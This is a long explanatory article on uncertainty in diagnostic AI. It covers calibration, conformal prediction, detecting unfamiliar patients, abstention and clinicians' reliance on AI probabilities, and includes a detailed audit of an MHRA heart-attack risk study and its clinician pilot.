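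The same software can therefore be more reliable in one part of a hospital than in another. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, examined FDA-cleared software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The software's negative results were right 93% of the time when 15% of patients had a bleed, roughly the rate among the hospital's inpatients, and 98% of the time when 5% did, roughly the rate among its outpatients. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review on ear infections, recommends that diagnostic studies compare stated probabilities with outcomes. A hospital would have to repeat that comparison for each setting and after any change in equipment or software.

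### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses. The hospital chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the right diagnosis for about 90% of patients. It works with any model that outputs probabilities:

1. Take 99 patients with known diagnoses whose data played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
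2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* uses this score for coronary artery disease. If the true diagnosis got 80%, the score is 0.2, and higher scores mean worse predictions.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the threshold. For n cases and an error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
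4. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and include every diagnosis for which the answer is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. For a patient with probabilities of 50% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 15% for chronic lung disease, the set would contain pneumonia and heart failure. If pneumonia had 85%, it would be alone in the set. If four diagnoses had 25% each, the set would be empty. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung-cancer study with two possible outcomes, replaces an empty set with one containing both outcomes, so that the doctor can see the result is ambiguous.

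The method works because the new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, which is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those ranks, it is no higher than the threshold. This requires the new patient to come from the same population as the calibration cases, with nothing to distinguish her from them in advance. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and according to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), it is the only assumption the guarantee needs. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the sets will be larger.

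The guarantee is an average over patients, so the stated percentage can be much too high for a particular kind of patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) misreads it when it interprets a 95% set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. Suppose a hospital uses sets with a 90% guarantee. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 837 of its 900 patients with common conditions (93%), but for only 63 of its 100 patients with rare conditions (63%). Together that makes 900 of 1,000 patients, which is exactly the guaranteed 90%.

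*Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* found a milder version of this in 4,900 images from a pneumonia dataset. The standard method covered 90.0% of the images overall, as intended, but its coverage was 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other.

Hospitals can reduce this problem by calculating a separate threshold for each group. The fatty-liver paper cites work on skin images in which separate thresholds maintained coverage across demographic groups. This approach needs many more calibration cases, though, and rare diseases have few. At a 10% error rate, a group with fewer than nine cases has no usable threshold, because the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the set must include every diagnosis.

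Small calibration samples are a problem even without subgroups. The 90% is also an average over all the samples the hospital might have drawn, and the hospital has only one. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%, and with 999 cases, between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee, which holds for samples of any size, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small.

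Coverage can fall further below its target when the method is applied to new patients. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, four versions of the method were tested on patients from a different cohort with a coverage target of 95%. None got much above 85%, even though some included a correction for differences between the cohorts. By comparison, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2% for a target of 95% and 89.7% for a target of 90%, and shortfalls that small may be due to chance.

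A set can also be of little help even when it contains the right diagnosis. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets for images of cervical cells with the diagnoses several experts considered possible. The sets reliably included the true diagnosis but often added ones the experts thought unlikely. A doctor who treats every diagnosis in such a set as a serious possibility may order tests the patient doesn't need.

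### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

Calibration and conformal prediction both apply to patients like those in the hospital's sample, so the doctor also needs to know whether her patient resembles them. The model's probability may not show this. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes a specialist who saw language models make recommendations for patients whose circumstances were absent from the models' training data, with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case.

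The simplest check compares each entry in the record with the range in the training data. This catches a 12-year-old in a model for adults, but not an unusual combination of ordinary values. A common measure for combinations is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the patient's list of values, μ is the list of averages in the training data, and Σ records how much the values vary and how strongly they move together. If the two kidney tests, creatinine and urea, have a correlation of 0.8, d² is 4.4 for a patient who is two standard deviations above average on both. It is 40 for a patient who is two above on creatinine and two below on urea. Neither value is alarming by itself, but hardly any training patients had this combination. With scans, the software usually applies the measure to the pattern inside the network, because distances between raw pixel values mean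 little.

The hospital has to choose the distance at which the software flags a patient. Suppose it chooses a distance that 5% of familiar patients exceed, and 20 of its next 1,000 patients are unfamiliar. The check will flag about 49 of the 980 familiar patients. If it also flags 16 of the 20 unfamiliar ones, three quarters of its flags will be false alarms. It will also miss any patient who is unusual in a way that nobody recorded, such as a recent stay in a country where malaria is common.

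Another approach is to build the check into the model. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes TRUECAM, which distinguishes two types of lung cancer using a network designed to be less certain the more an image differs from its training data. TRUECAM also uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible types, and an image is counted as unclassified if its set contains both. At a 5% error rate, this network gave a single type for 41,570 more pieces of tissue image than another method of estimating uncertainty, an increase of 31.4%. This is an advantage for a busy pathologist, but the figure doesn't measure how many unfamiliar images the system caught.

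### Disagreement between several models

Hospitals usually can't see inside commercial software, but they can run other models on the same scan and count how many agree with the software's result. Fang and colleagues trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with those of FDA-cleared software on 2,919 CT scans.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Share wrong |
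|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Disagreement flagged 454 of the software's 592 errors, but it also flagged 848 correct results. A radiologist who rejected every disputed result would therefore do more harm than good. She should read the disputed scans as she would without the software.

The 138 errors on which all the models agreed are more dangerous, because agreement would have reassured the radiologist. They mostly involved very small bleeds, or calcium deposits and other features that look like blood. Judging by the accuracies Fang and colleagues report, about 117 were bleeds that the software missed. Models that learn the same task from similar images tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so agreement among five models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent opinions.

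Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on how common bleeds are. At 5% prevalence, flagging the least-supported positive results could have improved accuracy by a relative 38%, with false alarms in only 0.14% of cases. For negative results at the same prevalence, the possible improvement was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. Both gains depend on radiologists correcting the errors in the flagged cases. The hospital would also need thousands of labelled scans to train the five models, since their performance kept improving up to about 10,000 scans.

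### Abstaining and passing the case to a clinician

Software can use any of these measures to decide when to abstain, that is, withhold its result and leave the case to a clinician. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch test of this idea by Verboom and colleagues. They used 41,469 screening mammograms from 2003 to 2018, half to set the thresholds and half to test the strategy. The AI estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate because, Verboom explains, deep networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone is a poor guide to certainty. When this uncertainty was low, the AI's result alone determined whether the woman was recalled for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

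The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty measure separated easier cases from harder ones. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the saving in work would be smaller in a clinic that sees many of them.

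The Dutch researchers calculated these figures from old readings by radiologists who had not been told that an AI was unsure. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians behave the same way when they know that the AI has abstained. The study recruited 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these. Each clinician judged three patients alone and six with an AI's score for each condition. For half of the clinicians, the software hid the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The figures below cover only the conditions for which the AI was mostly wrong.

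| | Correct diagnoses | Disease missed when present | Disease diagnosed when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong AI scores shown | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| AI abstained | 64% | 46% | 21% |

Abstention nearly restored the clinicians' accuracy, but they missed more disease and made fewer false diagnoses than they did without AI. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but clinicians also withheld needed treatment significantly more often. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group had first confirmed that they understood what abstention meant. The scores the AI did show may also have drawn attention away from the conditions without scores.

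A system used in a hospital would probably do worse than the one in the experiment. The researchers already knew the right diagnoses and chose by hand which predictions to hide, so only 10% of the hidden predictions were correct. A hospital system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones and hide some correct ones.

Language models need a different way of measuring uncertainty, because a written diagnosis doesn't come from a fixed list with a probability for each entry. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice medical questions and building conformal sets from the probabilities of the answer options, but doctors rarely have such options. In *The value of doubt*, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) discuss ConfiDx, a language model trained to identify when a patient's record contains too little information for a definite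 diagnosis. This kind of abstention is helpful because it gives the doctor a reason to gather more information.

### What clinicians do with a displayed probability

Even an accurate probability helps only if clinicians combine it properly with what they know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions as probabilities and found that their average performance did not improve, though it did when they were given more information about the patient. The radiologists gave the probabilities too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading.

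The second mistake can be large. Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. Seeing the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the AI responded to the same shadow and the radiologist counts its result as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 16:9, or 64%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The Dutch mammography strategy divides the work this way.

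In other experiments, clinicians relied too much on the AI. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American radiologists, oncologists and other breast-care professionals to diagnose ultrasound images with a model that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased their trust and reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the AI. But participants saw the different displays in a fixed order, and a model is presumably less confident about harder images, so practice and difficulty may explain part of these effects.

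In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts who saw uncertainty scores still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers then added an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. Some respondents became more confident because the explanation matched their own doubts, though shared doubts are a questionable reason to trust a prediction more.

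The clearest comparison of results with and without a confidence display is a study of pharmacists rather than diagnosticians. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues randomly assigned 30 American pharmacists to one of two kinds of AI help in checking whether a bottle contained the right pills. One gave only a verdict, and the other also showed a chart of the model's predicted probabilities. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without.

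| Situation | Bottles | Correct without AI | Correct with AI verdict only | Correct with AI verdict and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI approved it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejected it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejected it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approved it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty did better in three of the four situations, including both where the AI was wrong. Yet they were right less often overall (93.1% versus 94.2%) because they rejected more of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, which was by far the most common situation. They may still have done patients more good, since an unnecessary second check takes time but a wrong drug can cause injury.

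There is only fragile evidence for the finding Lester and colleagues emphasise, that the uncertainty display protected against wrongly approving a drug. Only two bottles per pharmacist tested it, giving 30 decisions in each group, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is two decisions. The researchers also lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98% to 79% to get enough errors to study. With a more accurate AI, bad advice would be rarer, so the harm from doubting good advice would matter more overall.

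These experiments don't show that displaying a probability reliably improves diagnosis. UCSF lists a randomised study that addresses this more directly by testing whether 95% confidence intervals around AI predictions help clinicians diagnose patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

### Five questions about one result

Suppose a breathless 70-year-old woman gets the result "pneumonia, 96%". Her doctor can work through five questions, starting with those whose answers could make the result worthless.

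1. **Are the inputs right?** The doctor checks that the X-ray and blood tests belong to this patient and are recent, that the units are correct, and that nobody has entered a missing value as zero. If she finds an error, she corrects it and runs the model again before going any further.

2. **Is this patient like those the model was tested on?** The doctor looks at the age range, the type of ward and the equipment in the validation study, and at any warning from the software. If the patient doesn't fit, the doctor should proceed as though she had no AI result. She shouldn't take a missing or unreliable result as evidence against pneumonia.

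3. **Is the cited evidence present in the patient?** If the explanation lists a fever and a shadow in the right lung, the doctor takes the temperature and looks at the X-ray. If either is missing, the model may have relied on a false finding, or the explanation may be unfaithful. If both are there, they support pneumonia as they would without AI, but she shouldn't raise the model's probability because of them, since the model has probably counted them already.

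4. **How often are results at this score right?** If the hospital's records show that 150 of 200 similar results were right, the doctor should start from 75%, not 96%. She should adjust that figure only for things the model didn't know, such as a family member with the same infection.

5. **What would the clinician have concluded alone?** The doctor should use the diagnosis she wrote down before she saw the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If the doctor's own diagnosis was heart failure, she should look for the finding that accounts for the difference and order a test that can distinguish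 the two conditions. If it was also pneumonia, she should ask whether she and the model relied on the same shadow, because in that case the agreement adds little.

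## A worked audit of a heart-attack risk model

The neural network that gave the same 97% to a right and a wrong result comes from a study with enough published detail for an outsider to audit. Researchers at Brunel University ran the study with the MHRA's expert group of healthcare professionals, regulators and data scientists. Alattal and colleagues showed the group three models and their explanations in four workshops, then tested the AI's output with eight clinicians from outside the group.

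The models predicted whether a patient had a heart attack. The researchers used 10,000 synthetic patients, which software had generated to resemble the anonymised records of British general practices. Each patient had 22 variables, such as age, smoking and chronic illnesses. The researchers split the patients into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

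| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The random forest did best on every measure. Among 1,000 patients of whom 130 are ill, it would find 108 and raise about 26 false alarms, while the network would find 98 and raise about 130. The regulators in the group preferred a simpler model, such as logistic regression or a simple random forest, if it performed comparably. This preference counts against the network, which is the hardest to interpret and the least accurate. It doesn't settle the choice between logistic regression and the forest, because logistic regression raises five times as many false alarms, and a forest with many trees is also hard to interpret.

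The network's AUC of 0.80 needs checking because it is exactly the average of the network's sensitivity and specificity, (0.75 + 0.85) / 2. A program returns that average if it calculates the AUC from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. The other two AUCs are well above their corresponding averages (0.90 against 0.815, and 0.96 against 0.90). The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the network separates ill from healthy patients better than its reported AUC indicates.

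The researchers then ranked the factors in each model, using odds ratios for logistic regression, the mean decrease in Gini impurity for the random forest, and permutation importance for the network. The table shows each factor's rank in each model's top five, with a dash if the factor was not in the top five.

| Factor | Place in logistic regression | Place in random forest | Place in neural network |
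|---|---|---|---|
| Angina heart attack | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | – | 1 | 2 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2 | – | 3 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 4 | – | 4 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 3 | – | – |
| Living in the North East | 5 | – | – |
| Weight | – | 3 | – |
| Systolic blood pressure | – | 4 | – |
| Variation in systolic blood pressure | – | 5 | – |
| Smoking status | – | – | 5 |

### Questions a reviewer should ask about the rankings

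Most of these factors seem medically reasonable, but some need a closer look. The questions below come from an analysis of the published tables and are not findings of the study.

**Does "angina heart attack" overlap with the outcome?** In the logistic regression, "angina heart attack" has an odds ratio of 53.4 (interval 39 to 75), which would raise a patient's risk from 5% to 74%. The next largest odds ratio is 3.95, for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). A history of angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) or of an earlier heart attack should raise the risk. But a factor this dominant may partly record the event that the model is supposed to predict, which is called leakage. If a doctor adds the entry after the patient's heart attack, the model's prediction will be based on a record of the heart attack itself. The model will then do well in tests but badly in the clinic,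 where it has to make predictions before that entry exists.

The public documentation doesn't resolve this. *CPRD Synthetic Cardiovascular Disease Data Specification* (Oues, 2020) lists 22 fields for the full dataset of 499,344 synthetic patients. One is a combined "stroke or heart attack", which *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data using synthetic data generators* (Draghi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses as an outcome to predict. None is angina, weight or a date. But the heart-attack models have angina heart attack, stroke and weight as separate predictors, so their data must differ from the published description.

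An earlier paper from Brunel and the MHRA, *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software* (Tucker, Wang and colleagues, 2020), makes leakage more of a concern because the outcome it describes covers both heart attacks and angina. The closest predictor to "angina heart attack" in its list is a family history of coronary artery disease. If the two are the same, the predictor doesn't leak the outcome, but an odds ratio of 53 would be far too large to believe.

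The developer could settle the question by checking in the original records whether each entry came before the heart attack. Without dates, the next best step is to delete the field, retrain all three models and report both sets of results. A fall in accuracy would show how much of the models' accuracy depends on the field, but it wouldn't prove leakage, since a true history of angina is also informative. Shuffling the field lowered the network's sensitivity from 0.75 to about 0.60, so the network would still have found most of the ill patients without it.

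In the model, living in the North East has an odds ratio of 1.98, and living in the West Midlands has one of 1.59. Both are relative to a reference region that the study doesn't name, and a different reference would change them. By these odds ratios, a patient with a 20% risk in the reference region would have a 33% risk in the North East with the same age, illnesses and blood pressure.

Region can stand in for causes of heart disease that the dataset doesn't measure, such as deprivation. It may also reflect differences in how practices record illness. Oues defines region as where the patient lives, but Tucker and colleagues define it as the region of the practice, which would make differences in recording a more likely explanation. A reviewer should class region as unexpected but possible, then add a deprivation score and retrain the model. If the odds ratio for region falls towards 1, deprivation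 explains the effect and is the better factor to use. Draghi and colleagues treat region, ethnicity and gender as possible sources of bias in this dataset because it may have too few patients from some groups.

Treatment for high blood pressure has an odds ratio of 1.9, but its interval runs from 0.95 to 3.58. Since this includes 1, the data are compatible with a slightly lower risk as well as a much higher one. Alattal and colleagues correctly explain that the interval for angina heart attack excludes 1, but they then apply the same interpretation to every factor in the table, which is wrong for blood pressure treatment. The order of the list is also uncertain. The intervals for the third through tenth factors all contain 1.8, so rheumatoid arthritis may not belong above type 2 diabetes or heavy smoking.

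The models' rankings may differ partly because each model measures importance differently. Age ranks first in the random forest and second in the network but isn't among the ten largest odds ratios, probably because its odds ratio is for a single year. The forest's measure, Gini importance, favours factors with many values, and four of the forest's top five are continuous measurements. Rheumatoid arthritis can have a large odds ratio even if few patients have it, but shuffling the values of a rare condition hardly changes the network's overall sensitivity.

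The regulators took the differences between the lists as a reason to assess several models before choosing one, and Alattal and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned differently. Assessing several models is sensible anyway, but these lists can't show what the models learned, because the importance measure also differs between models. Permutation importance works for all three models, so the researchers could have applied it to each, using the same test patients and performance measure. Any remaining differences between the lists would then be due to the models.

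**Would the results hold for real patients?** Tucker and colleagues compared synthetic records with the real ones behind them. Using a statistical test, they found no difference for 75% of pairs of variables, but for only 59% of sets of four. The three prediction models they tried performed similarly on both kinds of data, but all three mainly add up separate effects. A random forest relies more on combinations of factors, where the synthetic data were less accurate, so its large lead over logistic regression may shrink on real records.

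Checks against clinical knowledge are also less informative on synthetic data. The generator learned a network of links between variables from real records. Tucker and colleagues were surprised to find no clear link in that network between blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure. If a model trained on the generator's output handles that treatment oddly, the generator may be the cause.

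### Two results at 97%

The researchers used LIME to explain two of the network's results to the expert group.

| | Wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output | High risk, 97% | High risk, 97% |
| Heart attack in the data | No | Yes |
| Factors given for the result | Age over 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease, stroke, weight above 91.8 kg | Angina heart attack, age over 75 |

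The group accepted the factors in the wrong case as clinically valid, so a doctor looking for an implausible reason would not have found one. The researchers ran LIME 20 times on each patient to make sure the lists were stable. To test whether the lists were also faithful, they could have removed the atrial fibrillation from the first patient's record and checked how far the 97% fell.

Angina appears in the explanation only for the correct result. A 97% result without angina may therefore deserve less trust, but two patients are too few to establish this. To test it, the researchers would have to compare how often the network was right with and without angina in the record, among all patients with outputs near 97%.

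Clinicians and regulators agreed that high confidence in a correct result could reassure a doctor, and they considered the confident error a serious problem. They would have worried more if the network had been confident that a high-risk patient was at low risk. Alattal and colleagues recommend that developers investigate the causes whenever a model is confident and wrong.

One wrong result doesn't prove that 97% is misleading, since even a calibrated model would be wrong in 3 of every 100 cases it scored at 97%. The precision of 43% doesn't prove it either, because it covers everyone the network flagged, including patients who only just crossed the threshold. If the sample had the same share of ill patients as the 1,000 above, the network flagged about 2,280 of the 10,000, and about 975 of those were ill. Both of the following invented breakdowns fit these totals.

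| Network's output | Flagged patients | Ill, if 97% is accurate | Ill, if 97% is badly overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 485 (97%) | 250 (50%) |
| Below 95% | 1,780 | 490 (28%) | 725 (41%) |
| Total | 2,280 | 975 (43%) | 975 (43%) |

A 97% result is nearly conclusive under the first breakdown but only as informative as a coin toss under the second. The researchers could have found out which is closer to the truth without collecting new data, by counting how many patients had outputs near 97% and how many of those had heart attacks. Their ten rounds of testing had already produced an output for every patient from a network that had not trained on that patient.

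The network may overstate risk. Alattal and colleagues don't report the threshold for flagging patients, but if it is 50%, the average output for flagged patients is above 50%, while only 43% of them were ill. One common cause of overstatement is training on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, which developers often do when a disease is uncommon. With 13% of patients ill, an output of 97% from such a network would correspond to a true probability of about 83%, even if the network was calibrated on its training data.

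A hospital would need the same count for its own patients, and would also need to know what period the prediction covers. A 97% risk of a heart attack within ten years calls for different care from a 97% chance that one is happening now. The study's outcome records only whether a heart attack occurred.

### Eight clinicians and ten patients

For the pilot, the data scientists picked 50 records that were representative of the model's performance, and the clinical team chose ten of them. The AI was right about four high-risk and four low-risk patients, and wrong about one high-risk and one low-risk patient. Eight practising clinicians judged each patient from the same data the models used and named the factors that mattered most to them. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and the explanations before moving on to the next patient.

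Alattal and colleagues report the clinicians' diagnoses as a group, counting a patient as high-risk if at least half of the clinicians said so. Before they saw the AI's output, the clinicians were right about all five high-risk patients but only one low-risk patient. They disagreed with the AI about six patients and switched to its answer for five, including one where that answer was wrong. The last column below follows from these results.

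| Patients | Number | Majority right before | Majority right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, AI right | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Low-risk, AI right | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AI wrong | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Together the clinicians and the AI did better than the clinicians alone (6 of 10) or the AI alone (8 of 10). By majority, the clinicians accepted all four of the AI's good corrections. When the AI was wrong, they kept one of their two right answers and gave up the other, which the regulators saw as a sign of automation bias or badly calibrated trust. The study's only description of this error is that the AI "inaccurately diagnosed a high-risk case", so it isn't clear which patient it concerned. If the patient really was at high risk, the clinicians dropped a necessary warning. If the AI had wrongly called the patient high-risk, the result would probably be some unnecessary tests.

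The pilot can't show that the explanations caused the improvement. The clinicians saw the diagnosis, the confidence and the explanations together, and no comparison group saw only the diagnosis or took a second look without any of them. The group's diagnosis is also the majority view of only eight people, so when four consider a patient high-risk, one change of mind can reverse it.

The choice of patients also made the AI's warnings look more accurate than they were. Four of its five high-risk results in the pilot were right (80%), compared with 43% in the full test. Its low-risk results were also 80% right in the pilot, but about 96% right in the full test. All the good corrections changed a high-risk rating to low, where the network is more dependable. A clinician who learned from these ten patients to trust the AI's high-risk results as much as its low-risk ones would be mistaken.

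Another difficulty is that the clinicians judged risk, but the answer key recorded whether a heart attack had occurred. One patient was 84, and five of the eight clinicians considered a past stroke a significant risk factor. The network rated this patient low-risk because there was no atrial fibrillation, angina or diabetes, and the data recorded no heart attack. A patient can be at high risk and still not have a heart attack, so the clinicians may have judged the risk correctly. The regulators also noted that such patients might have had a heart attack after the data ended.

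The doubt about the "angina heart attack" field also applies to the pilot. For two other low-risk patients, the network relied mainly on the absence of angina, while six clinicians pointed to slightly raised cholesterol and erectile dysfunction. If the field leaks the outcome, a negative entry meant that no heart attack had occurred. The clinicians would then have improved their score by adopting answers based on information that no model would have when predicting a real patient's risk.

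Clinicians and the AI mostly agreed on the main factors for high-risk patients. For one such patient, seven of the eight clinicians put angina in their top three, as LIME did, but only two listed atrial fibrillation, which was also in LIME's list. The method made agreement more likely, because the researchers ran LIME ten times and counted any factor that reached the top three at least once. All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, particularly when the AI agreed with what they knew.

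### What regulators and clinicians concluded

Regulators valued global explanations most. They wanted to see which factors drive a model, have clinicians compare these with medical knowledge, and find out which patient groups the model works badly for. Clinicians were more interested in overall performance and regulatory approval. Before first using a model, they wanted a short, non-technical briefing on the data and clinical considerations behind it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes a workshop the agency later held on what explainability means to different groups.

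The two groups' interests were reversed for local explanations. Regulators had little interest in the reasons for a single result, but they wanted evidence that clinicians could use such reasons safely. Clinicians said that local explanations increased their trust. However, clinicians in the workshops found LIME's bar charts confusing and too slow for a busy clinic, especially when they had to work out how several factors combined. The data scientists had thought the charts simple. Alattal and colleagues conclude that local explanations are essential for clinicians, but the pilot never measured the explanations' effect separately, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that clinicians like having them.

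The researchers used ExMatrix to generate counterfactuals for the random forest. It searches the forest's decision paths for the nearest one that leads to a different result. The original display showed the paths from every tree and overwhelmed the group. A simplified version with one bar per factor was easier to read, but clinicians still thought it would take too long in practice. The experts considered counterfactuals very useful in principle, provided that they offer several feasible changes and leave out age, gender and medical history.

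In one example, the display moved a patient from high risk to low by removing angina, type 2 diabetes and erectile dysfunction and lowering the patient's age. Alattal and colleagues interpret this as a reason to focus on treating the three conditions. But if the model's inputs record only whether a patient has ever had a diagnosis, even successful treatment wouldn't change the patient's result. Erectile dysfunction is also often an early sign of diseased arteries, so treating it wouldn't necessarily make a heart attack less likely.

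## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

The heart-attack pilot couldn't show what the explanations contributed to the clinicians' decisions. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need clinicians to judge cases alone, with the AI's suggestion, and with both the suggestion and an explanation. The difference between the last two results is the effect of the explanation. Some of the suggestions also have to be wrong, and the researchers have to analyse those cases separately, because otherwise an explanation that makes clinicians accept every suggestion will look like an improvement.

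### Designing the experiment

Some studies leave out the condition in which clinicians see only the AI's suggestion. Novak (2026) tested software that marks abnormalities on head scans with an overlay. Thirty readers from four NHS trusts interpreted 150 scans without the software and then with it two weeks later. Their sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, and their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Either change could come from the software's suggestion or from the overlay, because the readers never saw one without the other.

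Practice and memory can also distort the comparison. If everyone works alone first and with explanations last, they may improve only because they have got used to the task. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order and leaving time between sessions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries in two sessions at least four weeks apart, with AI assistance for half of the cases in each session.

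An explanation's overall effect on clinicians' accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. For example, an explanation might raise accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 12 points when the AI is wrong.

| Share of AI suggestions that are wrong | Contribution of cases where the AI is right | Contribution of cases where the AI is wrong | Net effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
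| 5% | +3.8 points | −0.6 points | +3.2 points |
| 20% | +3.2 points | −2.4 points | +0.8 points |
| 50% | +2.0 points | −6.0 points | −4.0 points |

The same explanation looks helpful in the first experiment and harmful in the last. Researchers often raise the software's error rate on purpose, as they did in the pharmacists' experiment. To estimate the effect of explanations in its own practice, a hospital should therefore weight the separate results for right and wrong suggestions by its own software's error rate. The estimate may still be too favourable, because clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

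### Why ratings of trust are not enough

Asking clinicians what they think of an explanation is much easier than running such an experiment. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. In 21 of them, the researchers did not measure whether the explanations changed a diagnosis. The table shows how often studies that set out to measure an outcome found that explanations improved it.

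| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, mostly as clinicians rated it | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Resistance to wrong AI results | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Explanations do best on outcomes that rely on clinicians' opinions and worst on the outcome that matters most for safety, although six studies are too few to give a reliable percentage. The evidence is weak throughout because about two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues considered only eight studies to be at low risk of bias.

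Trust ratings don't measure whether the trust is justified. An explanation that makes a doctor trust every result more will raise her rating, but it will also make her more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. One of the reviewed studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often understood the explanations less well than they thought. In an eye-tracking study that the review also cites, physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

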